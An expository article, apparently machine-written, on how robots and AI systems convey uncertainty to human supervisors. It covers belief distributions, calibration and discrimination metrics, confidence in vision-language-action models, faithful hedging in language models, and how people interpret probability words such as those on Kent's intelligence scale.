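# How robots tell human supervisors that they are unsure: hedges, probability words and their alternatives

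## What the robot is unsure of and what the supervisor must decide

An autonomous robot carries out a task without a person steering each movement, but few such robots work entirely alone. Robots now make deliveries on college campuses and in hospitals, sort stock in warehouses and search for missing people. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes the operators, here called supervisors, who watch these robots from a distance and step in when something goes wrong. One supervisor often watches several robots. Some supervisors watch camera feeds continuously, and others look only when they get an alert. In both cases, the robot's software has information about the robot's state that the supervisor lacks. A robot communicates uncertainty when it shares some of this information by signaling, in words or otherwise, that it may be about to make a mistake.

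Calling a robot "unsure" means only that its software has assigned probabilities to the possible answers and no single answer has nearly all of the total. It doesn't imply anything about whether the robot has feelings.

### Continue, check or take over

The supervisor can let the robot continue, check what it is doing, or take over. Letting it continue can have serious consequences if the robot is wrong. Checking takes time that the supervisor may need for another robot. Taking over takes even longer, and the supervisor does not always do better than the robot.

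In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel maps, each with a point where the robot got stuck or chose badly. Participants could step in once per map by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground it covered. The 11 novices stepped in earliest, and their help did not significantly change the robot's coverage. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants waited longer and improved coverage overall, though on one map the robot did better without anybody's help. Five experienced people are too few to support firm conclusions about expertise. The novice result is more useful to a designer because it suggests that prompting someone to intervene does not guarantee a better outcome.

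The supervisor's attention is also limited. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes a trade-off in escalation, the point at which a system hands a decision up to a person: interrupting the person causes delay and takes up their attention, but letting the system decide alone risks an error that nobody can undo. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that treat sharing one operator among several robots as an allocation and scheduling problem, in which the operator's time is the scarce resource.

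Claude Code, a coding agent, asks by default for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that such frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users check fewer individual actions but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. Like a robot's supervisor, the user of a coding agent must choose what to watch.

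### Four kinds of doubt

Someone tells a robot arm at a workbench to fetch "the blue box". Three boxes are in view, and the software gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 of being the one the person wants. A belief distribution is a set of probabilities like this, with one for each possible answer and a total of one. The arm will reach for the first box unless somebody stops it, and it estimates a 30% chance that this box is the wrong one.

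The three figures don't show why the robot is unsure. The light may be too poor for the camera to separate blue from grey, so the robot is unsure what it sees. Or the camera may work perfectly, but two of the boxes are blue and the robot is unsure which one the speaker meant. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish these cases with household examples. A robot told to pick up a toy car from under the table, with the car out of view, lacks information. A robot told to pick up "the apple" from a table with several apples has an ambiguous instruction. They also include vagueness, as in an order to clean a table "thoroughly" when nobody has specified how clean that is. Moving the camera may resolve the uncertainty about the toy car, but not about which apple the speaker meant.

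The arm may also pick up the right box but drop it. This is doubt about whether the action will succeed. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot carrying a book, where a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that the gripper holds the book. Finally, the task may be beyond the robot's ability because the box is too heavy or too wide for the gripper. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, insist on separating inability from doubt about perception, since a robot can be able to do a job but unsure which object it is looking at. An arm can also identify a box with near certainty but be unable to lift it.

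*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) divides uncertainty differently, into doubt about which objects matter, doubt about where they are, and doubt about what physical interactions the task needs. It matters more that the categories call for different responses than how many there are. For Quartey, an ambiguous request may call for clarification, doubt about an effect may call for another observation, and an infeasible plan may call for a different skill.

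A supervisor who hears that a robot is "80% sure" an instruction is clear still needs to know what the other 20% is. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, by comparing expected costs. In its cost table, a needless question about a clear instruction has a cost of 1. Acting on an ambiguous instruction has a cost of 5, on an impossible one 3, and on an unsafe one 20. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise ambiguous. Acting has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*), and asking has an expected cost of *p*, because a question about an ambiguous instruction has no cost. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost only when *p* is above 5/6, about 83%. The threshold is 2/3 if the alternative is that the task is impossible, and 18/19, about 95%, if the alternative is that it is unsafe.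 A robot that is 80% sure the instruction is clear should therefore act if the alternative is impossibility, but ask if it is ambiguity or danger. These costs state a preference, as Derner says, and another operator would choose different ones.

Merging the kinds of uncertainty into one figure is also risky because a mistake in one part of the task can affect the others. If the robot has a 0.70 chance of having identified the right box and a 0.90 chance of a firm grip, the chance that the whole fetch succeeds seems to be 0.63. That is correct only if 0.90 is the chance of a firm grip when the box is the right one. Quartey warns that one mistaken identification can affect the robot's reading of the request, its choice of grip and its updated map of the scene, which may then agree because they share the mistake.

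The list of answers can also leave out the correct one. The arm's probabilities add up to one over the three boxes in view. If the person wants a box in the next room, that box gets no probability, and the arm will report 70% for a choice that is certain to be wrong.

All of this concerns doubt about what the robot is doing or about to do, which is what the supervisor must decide whether to stop. A forecast is different, even when it uses the same words. If the robot says "This is probably the right box", somebody can find out now by looking or asking, and the supervisor can halt the arm in the meantime. If it says "The corridor will probably be busy at noon", nobody can check yet, and stopping the robot does not reduce the traffic. Sun and colleagues make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance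 in the world. This does not match the distinction between present actions and forecasts, because chance also affects the robot's own actions, as when a grip slips on a wet surface.

### Doubt on both sides

The person has doubts of her own. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a cycle with six places where uncertainty enters, three on each side. The blue box passes through all of them:

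1. The person may not be certain which box she needs (human uncertainty).
2. She may or may not show it, with a filler word, a frown or a shrug (human output).
3. The robot may or may not detect that sign (robot input).
4. The robot has its own doubt about the scene (robot uncertainty).
5. It expresses that doubt well or badly, through speech, face, movement or light (robot output).
6. The person understands the expression or misreads it (human input), and what she does next starts the cycle again.

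The paper is a short conceptual piece with no experiment, and it is too optimistic about the fourth step. Leusmann and colleagues hold that a robot's uncertainty, unlike a person's, can be measured directly, as the prediction accuracy of an action. A program's score can be read directly, but Quartey cautions that such a score is not automatically a reliable probability, so it may not match how often the program is right. The loop is more useful as a reminder of where a failure may lie. If the person never showed that she was unsure which box she needed, better wording from the robot may not stop it from fetching the wrong one.

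### Six ways to pass on 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05

At the output step the arm has several forms to choose from.

| Form | Example | What reaches the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge (a phrase that weakens a statement) | "I think this is the one you want." | Some doubt, with no amount and no alternative |
| Probability word | "This is probably the one you want." | A rough amount |
| Numerical statement | "I am 70% confident this is the one you want." | The top figure, but not how the other 30% divides |
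| Visual display | Three bars of different heights, one beside each box on a screen | All three figures, if she looks |
| Hesitant reach | The arm starts towards the first box, stops, turns to the second, then goes on to the first | That there is a rival and which one it is, with no amount |
| Question | "Do you mean this one or the one beside it?" | Two candidates and a request to choose |

The spoken examples are minimal, and a longer sentence could give more information, such as "Probably this one, but it may be the one on the left." The 70% statement would be the same if the other boxes had probabilities of 0.15 each, although the arm would then have no obvious second choice to ask about. With the actual figures, a question about the two most likely boxes covers 95% of the probability. Unlike a hedge, a question also normally delays the fetch until somebody answers.

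The hesitant reach is a social cue, which people read as they would another person's behaviour. Bector and colleagues point out that displays and figures make the supervisor watch an extra screen or interpret statistical terms, which is harder when she is busy with a physical task, whereas a working arm is already moving.

### Trust, reliance and two tests of confidence

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach her goals when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is behaviour, whether she accepts, checks or overrides what the machine does. People can rely on a machine too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. They can also rely on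 it too little, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and have no time to engage it. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that anyone made better decisions.

Whether a supervisor should rely on the robot depends partly on the calibration and discrimination of its confidence. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the success rate. If it is good, about 70% of the actions given 70% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right actions from wrong ones.

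A robot's stated confidence can be well calibrated without helping the supervisor choose which fetches to check. Suppose two robot arms each attempt 100 fetches and get 70 right. The first announces 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one fetch from another. The second announces 90% on 60 fetches, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated. If the supervisor has time to check 40 of an arm's fetches, she can only pick the first arm's at random, and would catch 12 of its 30 errors on average. With the second arm, she can check the 40 doubtful fetches and catch 24.

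One common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right action had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, the first arm scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and the second scores 0.79. If the second arm announced 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%, its calibration would be poor but its discrimination would not change. The supervisor would still catch 24 errors if she had learned to treat "80%" as a warning.

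Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested software agents running on 15 language models and found noticeably better calibration in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks but not on a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The agents were not robots, but the result suggests that good calibration does not prove a system can pick out its own errors.

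The same calculation works for hedges. If the second arm says "I'm not sure, but" on its 40 doubtful fetches and doesn't hedge on the other 60, it hedges on 24 of the 30 wrong fetches and 16 of the 70 right ones. Targeting is the degree to which a robot's hedges fall on the actions that are wrong.

### The argument for speaking up

The case for a robot that voices its doubt can now be put as an argument with four premises.

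1. The system's estimate tracks its errors: confidence is lower when the action is wrong.
2. The wording carries the estimate: different levels of doubt produce different sentences.
3. The listener recovers the estimate from the wording.
4. The listener acts on it selectively, checking the doubtful actions and leaving the others alone, at a cost worth paying.

If all four premises hold, the supervisor is better off hearing the robot's doubt than not hearing it. Any one of them can fail while the others hold. The first arm fails the first premise, however well it speaks. An arm that says "I think" before every sentence fails the second. The third fails if the supervisor takes "I think" as politeness, and the fourth fails if the supervisor understands the doubt but then checks everything or nothing.

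The last premise depends on how much time a check takes and how much time a wrong box wastes. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals a wrong box in time, and each wrong box that slips through wastes five minutes. Over 100 fetches by the second arm, the supervisor loses 150 minutes by checking nothing, 100 by checking every fetch, and 70 by checking only the 40 hedged ones (40 minutes of checks and 30 minutes for the six errors that slip through). If a wrong box wastes only a minute and a half, the supervisor loses 45 minutes by checking nothing and 49 by checking the hedged fetches, so it is better to ignore the hedges even though they are accurate.

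Most participants in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but the simulated robot never asked, so the study doesn't show whether requests would have led to better interventions. An experiment in which hedges fail to help is also hard to interpret until we know which premise was false, because hedges placed on the wrong actions would mislead even a listener who understood them perfectly. The argument also compares speech only with silence. A bar on a screen or a pause in the arm's movement could satisfy the same four premises, with "signal" in place of "wording", and might have fewer drawbacks.

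## How a system turns an internal estimate into a sentence

Before a robot says "This is probably the one you want," its software produces a belief distribution, reduces it to a number, and picks a phrase for that number. Each step can lose or distort information. The argument for speaking up assumes that confidence is lower when the action is wrong, which depends on the first two steps, and that the wording conveys the estimate, which depends on the third.

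### From a belief distribution to a number

The simplest measure is the probability of the top answer, which is 0.70 for the arm choosing between three boxes. Entropy uses the whole distribution instead:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each answer, ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat. For the three boxes, the terms are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.15, so the entropy is about 0.75 nats. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, which for three boxes gives ln 3, or about 1.10. If the two less likely boxes had probabilities of 0.15 each, the entropy would rise to 0.82.

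Entropy can fall while the chance of error rises. Suppose the arm has ruled out one box and gives the other two a probability of 0.50 each. The entropy is then 0.69, lower than before, but the chance of fetching the wrong box has risen from 30% to 50%. An arm that hedged whenever its entropy passed 0.72 would hedge on the safer fetch but not on the riskier one. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a fetch needs the chance of error, which is one minus the top probability.

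Entropy is more useful for identifying the source of doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard method that compares several copies of a model. The entropy of the copies' averaged distribution is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual copies leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them. If two copies both give two boxes a probability of 0.50 each, the total is 0.69 nats, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one copy gives the boxes 0.90 and 0.10 and the other gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the total is still 0.69 nats, but 0.37 of it comes from disagreement. More training data could reduce that disagreement, but it would not clarify an order for "the blue box" when there are two blue boxes.

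### Checking the number against results

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the success rate. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts actions into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |success rate − average confidence|

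Here *n* is the number of actions in a group and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means the confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

The previous section's measure of discrimination is called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A robot that always announces 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

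The arms from the previous section, which each got 70 of 100 fetches right, score as follows.

| What the arm announces | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every fetch | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 fetches, 40% on the other 40 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 99% on the same 60 fetches, 80% on the other 40 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe a common method, Platt scaling, in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It uses test runs to fit a curve that converts the stated confidence into one closer to the observed success rate. The conversion normally keeps the actions in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC.

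### Where the estimate comes from

A classifier, such as the program that recognises the boxes, computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. A planner can simulate its plan many times and count how often the plan works. Both results depend on the program's assumptions; for example, a simulation that leaves out wet floors will not predict a slip on one.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers often average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and use the result as a confidence score. This score reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the answer, because the model divides probability between phrases such as "the left box" and "the box on the left" even though they mean the same thing.

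A system can also estimate its confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines confidence in an answer as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. If three of ten repeated answers contradict the model's answer, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Answers that differ only in wording count as agreeing. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time gets full confidence. The method also suits robots less well than chatbots because, as Zollo and Zemel point out, a robot may be unable to repeat a whole physical task just to see how often it succeeds.

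A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), Lin and colleagues asked a language model for percentages in 2022, then trained it to calibrate them better. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two cases. A statement of doubt can report an estimate from a separate method, or the model can estimate its confidence and express it in the same reply. In the second case, there is no separate number to check the wording against.

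### Confidence in the models that drive robots

Many robots now use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Some VLAs produce these commands as tokens, so each choice has a probability. OpenVLA, for example, splits a command into seven parts, such as a wrist rotation or the opening of the gripper, and picks the most probable value for each. Zollo and Zemel averaged the seven probabilities and treated the result as confidence in the whole task. Such an average can hide a low probability for one part. If six parts have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper has 0.40, the average is still 0.87.

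Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs, one of them also in compressed versions, on several sets of simulated household tasks. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. For confidence measured before the first movement, ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the highest ECE, on a set of long tasks where it succeeded in 53% of trials. A high success rate did not guarantee good calibration. Another model, UniVLA, succeeded in 97% of trials on one task set but had an ECE of 0.162. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because there were too few failures for overconfidence to explain it.

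In a control test, Zollo and Zemel replaced the confidence for each trial with the average for its model and task set, so it could no longer distinguish trials that would succeed from those that would fail. The Brier scores generally changed little, which suggests that the original confidence, an average of token probabilities at the start of the task, gave little indication of which trials would fail.

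Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues measured discrimination directly in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026). On tasks held out of training, simple summaries of the token probabilities, such as the average or maximum, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.63. With a real Franka robot arm, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than chance.

One explanation is that doubt about a movement doesn't always matter for the task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a VLA that learned from people who opened and closed the empty gripper at random. The model will be uncertain about those gripper commands, but they have no effect on success. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes a different problem. A failing run can look confident except for brief spikes of uncertainty near the failure, and averaging over the run dilutes them.

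The quality of the estimate also changes during a task. In six combinations that Zollo and Zemel tracked, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still give its next movement a high probability, because that probability is about the movement, not the whole task.

Predictors trained on the outcomes of earlier runs do better. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained small networks to predict success throughout a run. They trained each prediction to match the next one, and the last prediction to match the actual result. On unseen tasks, these networks and the earlier trained predictors used for comparison had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.86. For OpenVLA in simulation, a network given only the token probabilities reached 0.73, while the best simple summary reached 0.56, so the probabilities contain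 useful information that simple summaries lose. On the Franka arm, the best predictor reached 0.68.

The most advanced VLAs often use flow matching instead of producing action tokens. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they describe a movement. Römer and colleagues run a small group of such models side by side and measure how much their adjustments differ. This method detected failures with an overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

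Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network to monitor a VLA's internal activity and raise an alarm before a failure. Their main score counts only alarms that come in time, and random alarms would score 20% at best. On the largest set of simulated tasks, the network scored 67 to 68% on new trials of familiar tasks but 39 to 47% on unfamiliar ones. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones. An AI model labelled the time of each failure from video, so some labels may be wrong. Even so, the first premise looks weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where a supervisor probably needs warnings most.

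Podolinsky and colleagues also calculated a lower limit of 58 to 71%, depending on the settings, for the share of alarms that are right. This share depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of failures and also goes off in 20% of successful runs. If 30% of runs fail, 63% of the alarms are right. If only 5% of runs fail, 17% are right. The same alarm should produce "I will probably fail" on the harder job and "There is some chance that I will fail" on the easier one. Using the first sentence on the easier job would make the robot sound much less reliable than it is.

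### Machine self-confidence

Podolinsky and colleagues built a network that warns of a failure and predicts its type, such as a missed grasp. When the real robot did a familiar task, the network's predictions of the type were 171% more accurate than always guessing the most common one, but on an unfamiliar task they were only 8% more accurate.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the problem differently. They use "machine self-confidence" to mean a robot's assessment of its own competence at a task, and they break it into five factors:

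- User intent: has the robot turned the instruction into the right goal?
- Model validity: does its model of the world match what it observes?
- Solver quality: is its planning method good enough for this problem?
- Expected outcome: if it follows the plan, how likely is an acceptable result?
- Past experience: how have similar tasks gone?

The running example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network while a pursuer tries to intercept it. The vehicle might have an excellent plan for a network in which every route is dangerous. Solver quality would be high but the expected outcome poor, and the supervisor might cancel the trip. If the roads were safe but the planner had run out of time, the supervisor could give it more time. A single overall score could be the same in both cases.

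An earlier paper on the same framework, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), puts each factor on a scale from a complete lack of confidence to complete confidence. However, Israelsen and colleagues work out detailed calculations for only two factors, solver quality and expected outcome. User intent is especially difficult to assess, because a robot that has misunderstood an instruction may judge its plan by the same misunderstanding.

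Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a spoken-style report of the expected outcome, which appeared as text on a screen. A simulated robot had to cross a grid with craters and debris. For each layout, the software simulated the robot's plan 100 times and compared the results above an acceptable minimum with those below it. It converted the comparison into a score from −1 to 1, and the score into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." (The formula in the paper, taken literally, gives scores on only one side of zero, so the software presumably used a slightly different one.)

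The 155 participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. They failed significantly less often and abandoned more tasks with these reports than without them. Some participants received random labels instead but were left out of the statistical test of failures. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from the content of the reports and how much from a general reminder to be careful.

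### Why language models state too little doubt

If a language model writes the robot's sentences, it may leave out doubt that the software has detected. The evidence for this comes from chatbots and other text systems, not robots. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge fell on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers would still have had no hedge.

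Ulmer and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the training text, the context of the conversation and training that rewards helpfulness. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined the effect of training text alone by counting phrases such as "not sure" in small models' answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions. These models had received no further training from human feedback. None hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar questions. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly hedged, which suggests that the models copied the style of their training text. The test used few questions, and its models are far less capable than current ones, so it is better evidence of where hedging habits start than of how today's systems behave.

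A model's wording may not match its internal estimate, even when the estimate is good. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a match between the two "faithful calibration" and contrasts it with factual calibration, the sense of calibration used so far. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually estimate the model's internal confidence from how much its repeated answers agree, then have a second language model judge how confident the wording sounds.

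*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1. The scale gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. On a revised version of the scale, Liu and colleagues found scores of 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with prompts designed to raise the scores.

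Liu and colleagues then trained smaller models in two stages. In the first, the model answers a question several times and gives each sentence a numerical confidence. Training rewards it when these numbers match the agreement among its answers. The model also predicts how well its numbers match, and training gives extra weight to answers where the numbers match well and the prediction is accurate. In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, choosing from a list of hedges suited to each number.

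After training on 2,000 trivia questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 0.60 to 0.84 on average across ten sets of questions, and a Qwen model of the same size improved from 0.54 to 0.83. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the extra weighting, gave 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. The improvement carried over to mathematics and other subjects not covered in the training questions.

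These scores show that the wording matched the estimate, but they don't measure the estimate's accuracy. The trained Llama model had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than if it had always said 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wording was less faithful, but its Brier score was better, at 0.15. A robot that relied on the trained Llama model would satisfy the second premise well, because its wording would match its estimates, but it would do badly on the first because the estimates would be poor.

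In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models either to give a confidence score after the answer or to insert a marker whenever their reasoning seemed unreliable. Both methods sharply reduced overconfident errors on factual questions. The marker may suit a robot better because it can appear before the robot chooses an action.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that training a model to reason at length did not by itself make its wording more faithful to its internal confidence. They also found that three ways of estimating that confidence gave different faithfulness results for the same text. A model may therefore have no single internal estimate for its words to match, and a high faithfulness score may partly reflect the choice of estimator.

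### Fixed phrases or free wording

A designer can tie phrases to fixed ranges of the estimate, as Conlon and colleagues did, or let a language model choose its own hedges. With fixed ranges, the arm might make a plain statement at 0.90 or above, say "probably" from 0.60 up to 0.90, and say "This may be the one" below 0.60. The same estimate then always produces the same phrase, which makes the system easy to check.

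Fixed ranges still distort the estimate. An estimate of 0.61 gets the same phrase as 0.89, while 0.89 and 0.91 get different ones. In the simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the estimate updates every 0.4 seconds, so a value near a boundary could make the phrase switch back and forth. Ranges can also hide useful differences between estimates. If all of a robot's estimates fall between 0.90 and 0.99, it will never hedge, even if most of its errors are near 0.90.

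Fixed ranges also carry poor calibration into the robot's wording. The arm that announces 99% and 80% would say "probably" on 40 fetches but be right on only 16 of them. If the designer first recalibrates those estimates to 40%, the arm will say "This may be the one" instead.

Freely generated hedges can sound more natural and fit the situation better, but they may have little to do with the estimate. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial language models and found that their use of such expressions depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. In some cases the wording matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, and in others the wrong answers had the more confident wording.

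In a robot, the model that talks may not be the one that moves the arm. Zollo and Zemel note that current vision-language-action models (VLAs) can't be expected to answer questions about their confidence. If a separate language model answers for the VLA without receiving its estimate, "I think I can lift this" may sound plausible without reflecting the VLA's confidence.

The two-stage method that Liu and colleagues used is a compromise in which the number limits the choice of hedges and a language model fits one into the sentence. In their tests, the Llama model's faithfulness fell only from 0.84 for the numbers to 0.82 for the words, and the Qwen model's stayed at 0.83. Human raters preferred the results to those of an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness. But the raters judged the style of the hedges, not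 the probability they conveyed. A supervisor who hears "probably" on one fetch and "most likely" on the next may think that the robot has become more confident, even though both estimates were 0.70.

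## What people understand by probability words and numbers

If a robot arm with an estimate of 0.70 says "probably", the third premise of the argument for speaking up holds only if the supervisor takes this to mean about 70%. Few experiments have tested this with robots, but intelligence analysts, psychologists and climate scientists have studied the same words for decades.

### Kent's scale

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent (1964), who had worked on the report for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of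 the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a scale. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but gave this up because the evidence behind intelligence reports rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. For their second scale, they started with the numbers and used only five steps between impossibility and certainty. "Probable" and its synonyms, including "likely" and "we believe", meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

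Kent gave "possible" no number because he wanted to keep it for events that analysts could not put odds on at all. He also ruled out modified forms such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". The same distinction would be useful in a robot. A robot arm might say "It's possible that this is the one" because it gives a box a probability of 0.30, or because its camera has failed and it has no estimate.

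Some of Kent's colleagues thought the project was misguided. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. The scale never became compulsory, and Kent himself did not follow it exactly. He put "unlikely" at about 25% in his note to readers, but its synonym "probably not" at 30% in his chart.

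Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, from the same period, reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents answered within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

| Expression | Kent's figure | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
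|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Believe | Same as "probable" | 70% | 55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |
| Possibly | None | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Ruled out | 60% | 49% |

The analysts largely agreed on "probably", although the answers that Wark treated as significant still ranged from 50% to 90%. They did not agree on "believe", so supervisors may interpret a robot's "I believe this is the one" differently. Their answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two values. Where analysts and policy officers differed, the policy officers usually gave the lower figure, such as 70% for "probably". The policy officers, who read the reports, therefore tended to infer slightly less confidence than the analysts who wrote them intended. Wark ran the survey informally and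 warned that office discussion or supervisors' attitudes could have affected the answers.

### How far listeners differ

Later research confirmed that "possible" is an especially bad choice. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies in which people broadly agreed on what most expressions meant but split over "possible", with some placing it near zero and others near 50%. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The average was 42%, but an average may match very few people's answers when those answers split into two groups.

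Interpretations of other phrases vary nearly as much. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of the psychology of these expressions, reports that people have translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%. Only phrases for the middle and the ends of the scale, such as "about as likely as not" and "impossible", are unambiguous. Most people also underestimate how much others' interpretations differ from their own, so a designer who tests a phrase on herself will probably overestimate how clear it is to others.

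A supervisor who works with the same robot for months may have an advantage over the people in these surveys. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person tends to interpret a word consistently over time, even though people differ from one another. Other studies dispute this. If it is true, a supervisor could gradually learn that the robot's "probably" means about seven times in ten. Translation surveys can't show such learning, because the participants never find out whether the speaker was right.

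Ulmer and colleagues cite a finding that people hear a higher probability in the same expression when the event is common than when it is rare. A supervisor who has seen a robot arm drop three boxes this morning may therefore hear a higher probability in "I may drop this" than a colleague who has just started work would. The supervisor can then count the same evidence twice, because a good estimate from the robot already accounts for the three dropped boxes.

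The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words. One reason is that speakers often soften bad news, as when a doctor says "possibly" but means "probably", and listeners may try to correct for it. Official vocabularies can also fit ordinary usage badly. Teigen describes a health authority that recommended calling any risk above 1% "high". Students and even doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50%, and they took "low risk" to mean 5 to 10%, which the authority's scale would classify as high. In another study, people judged a complication rate of 2 in 1,000 to be worse when it was described as a high risk than when it was described as a low one.

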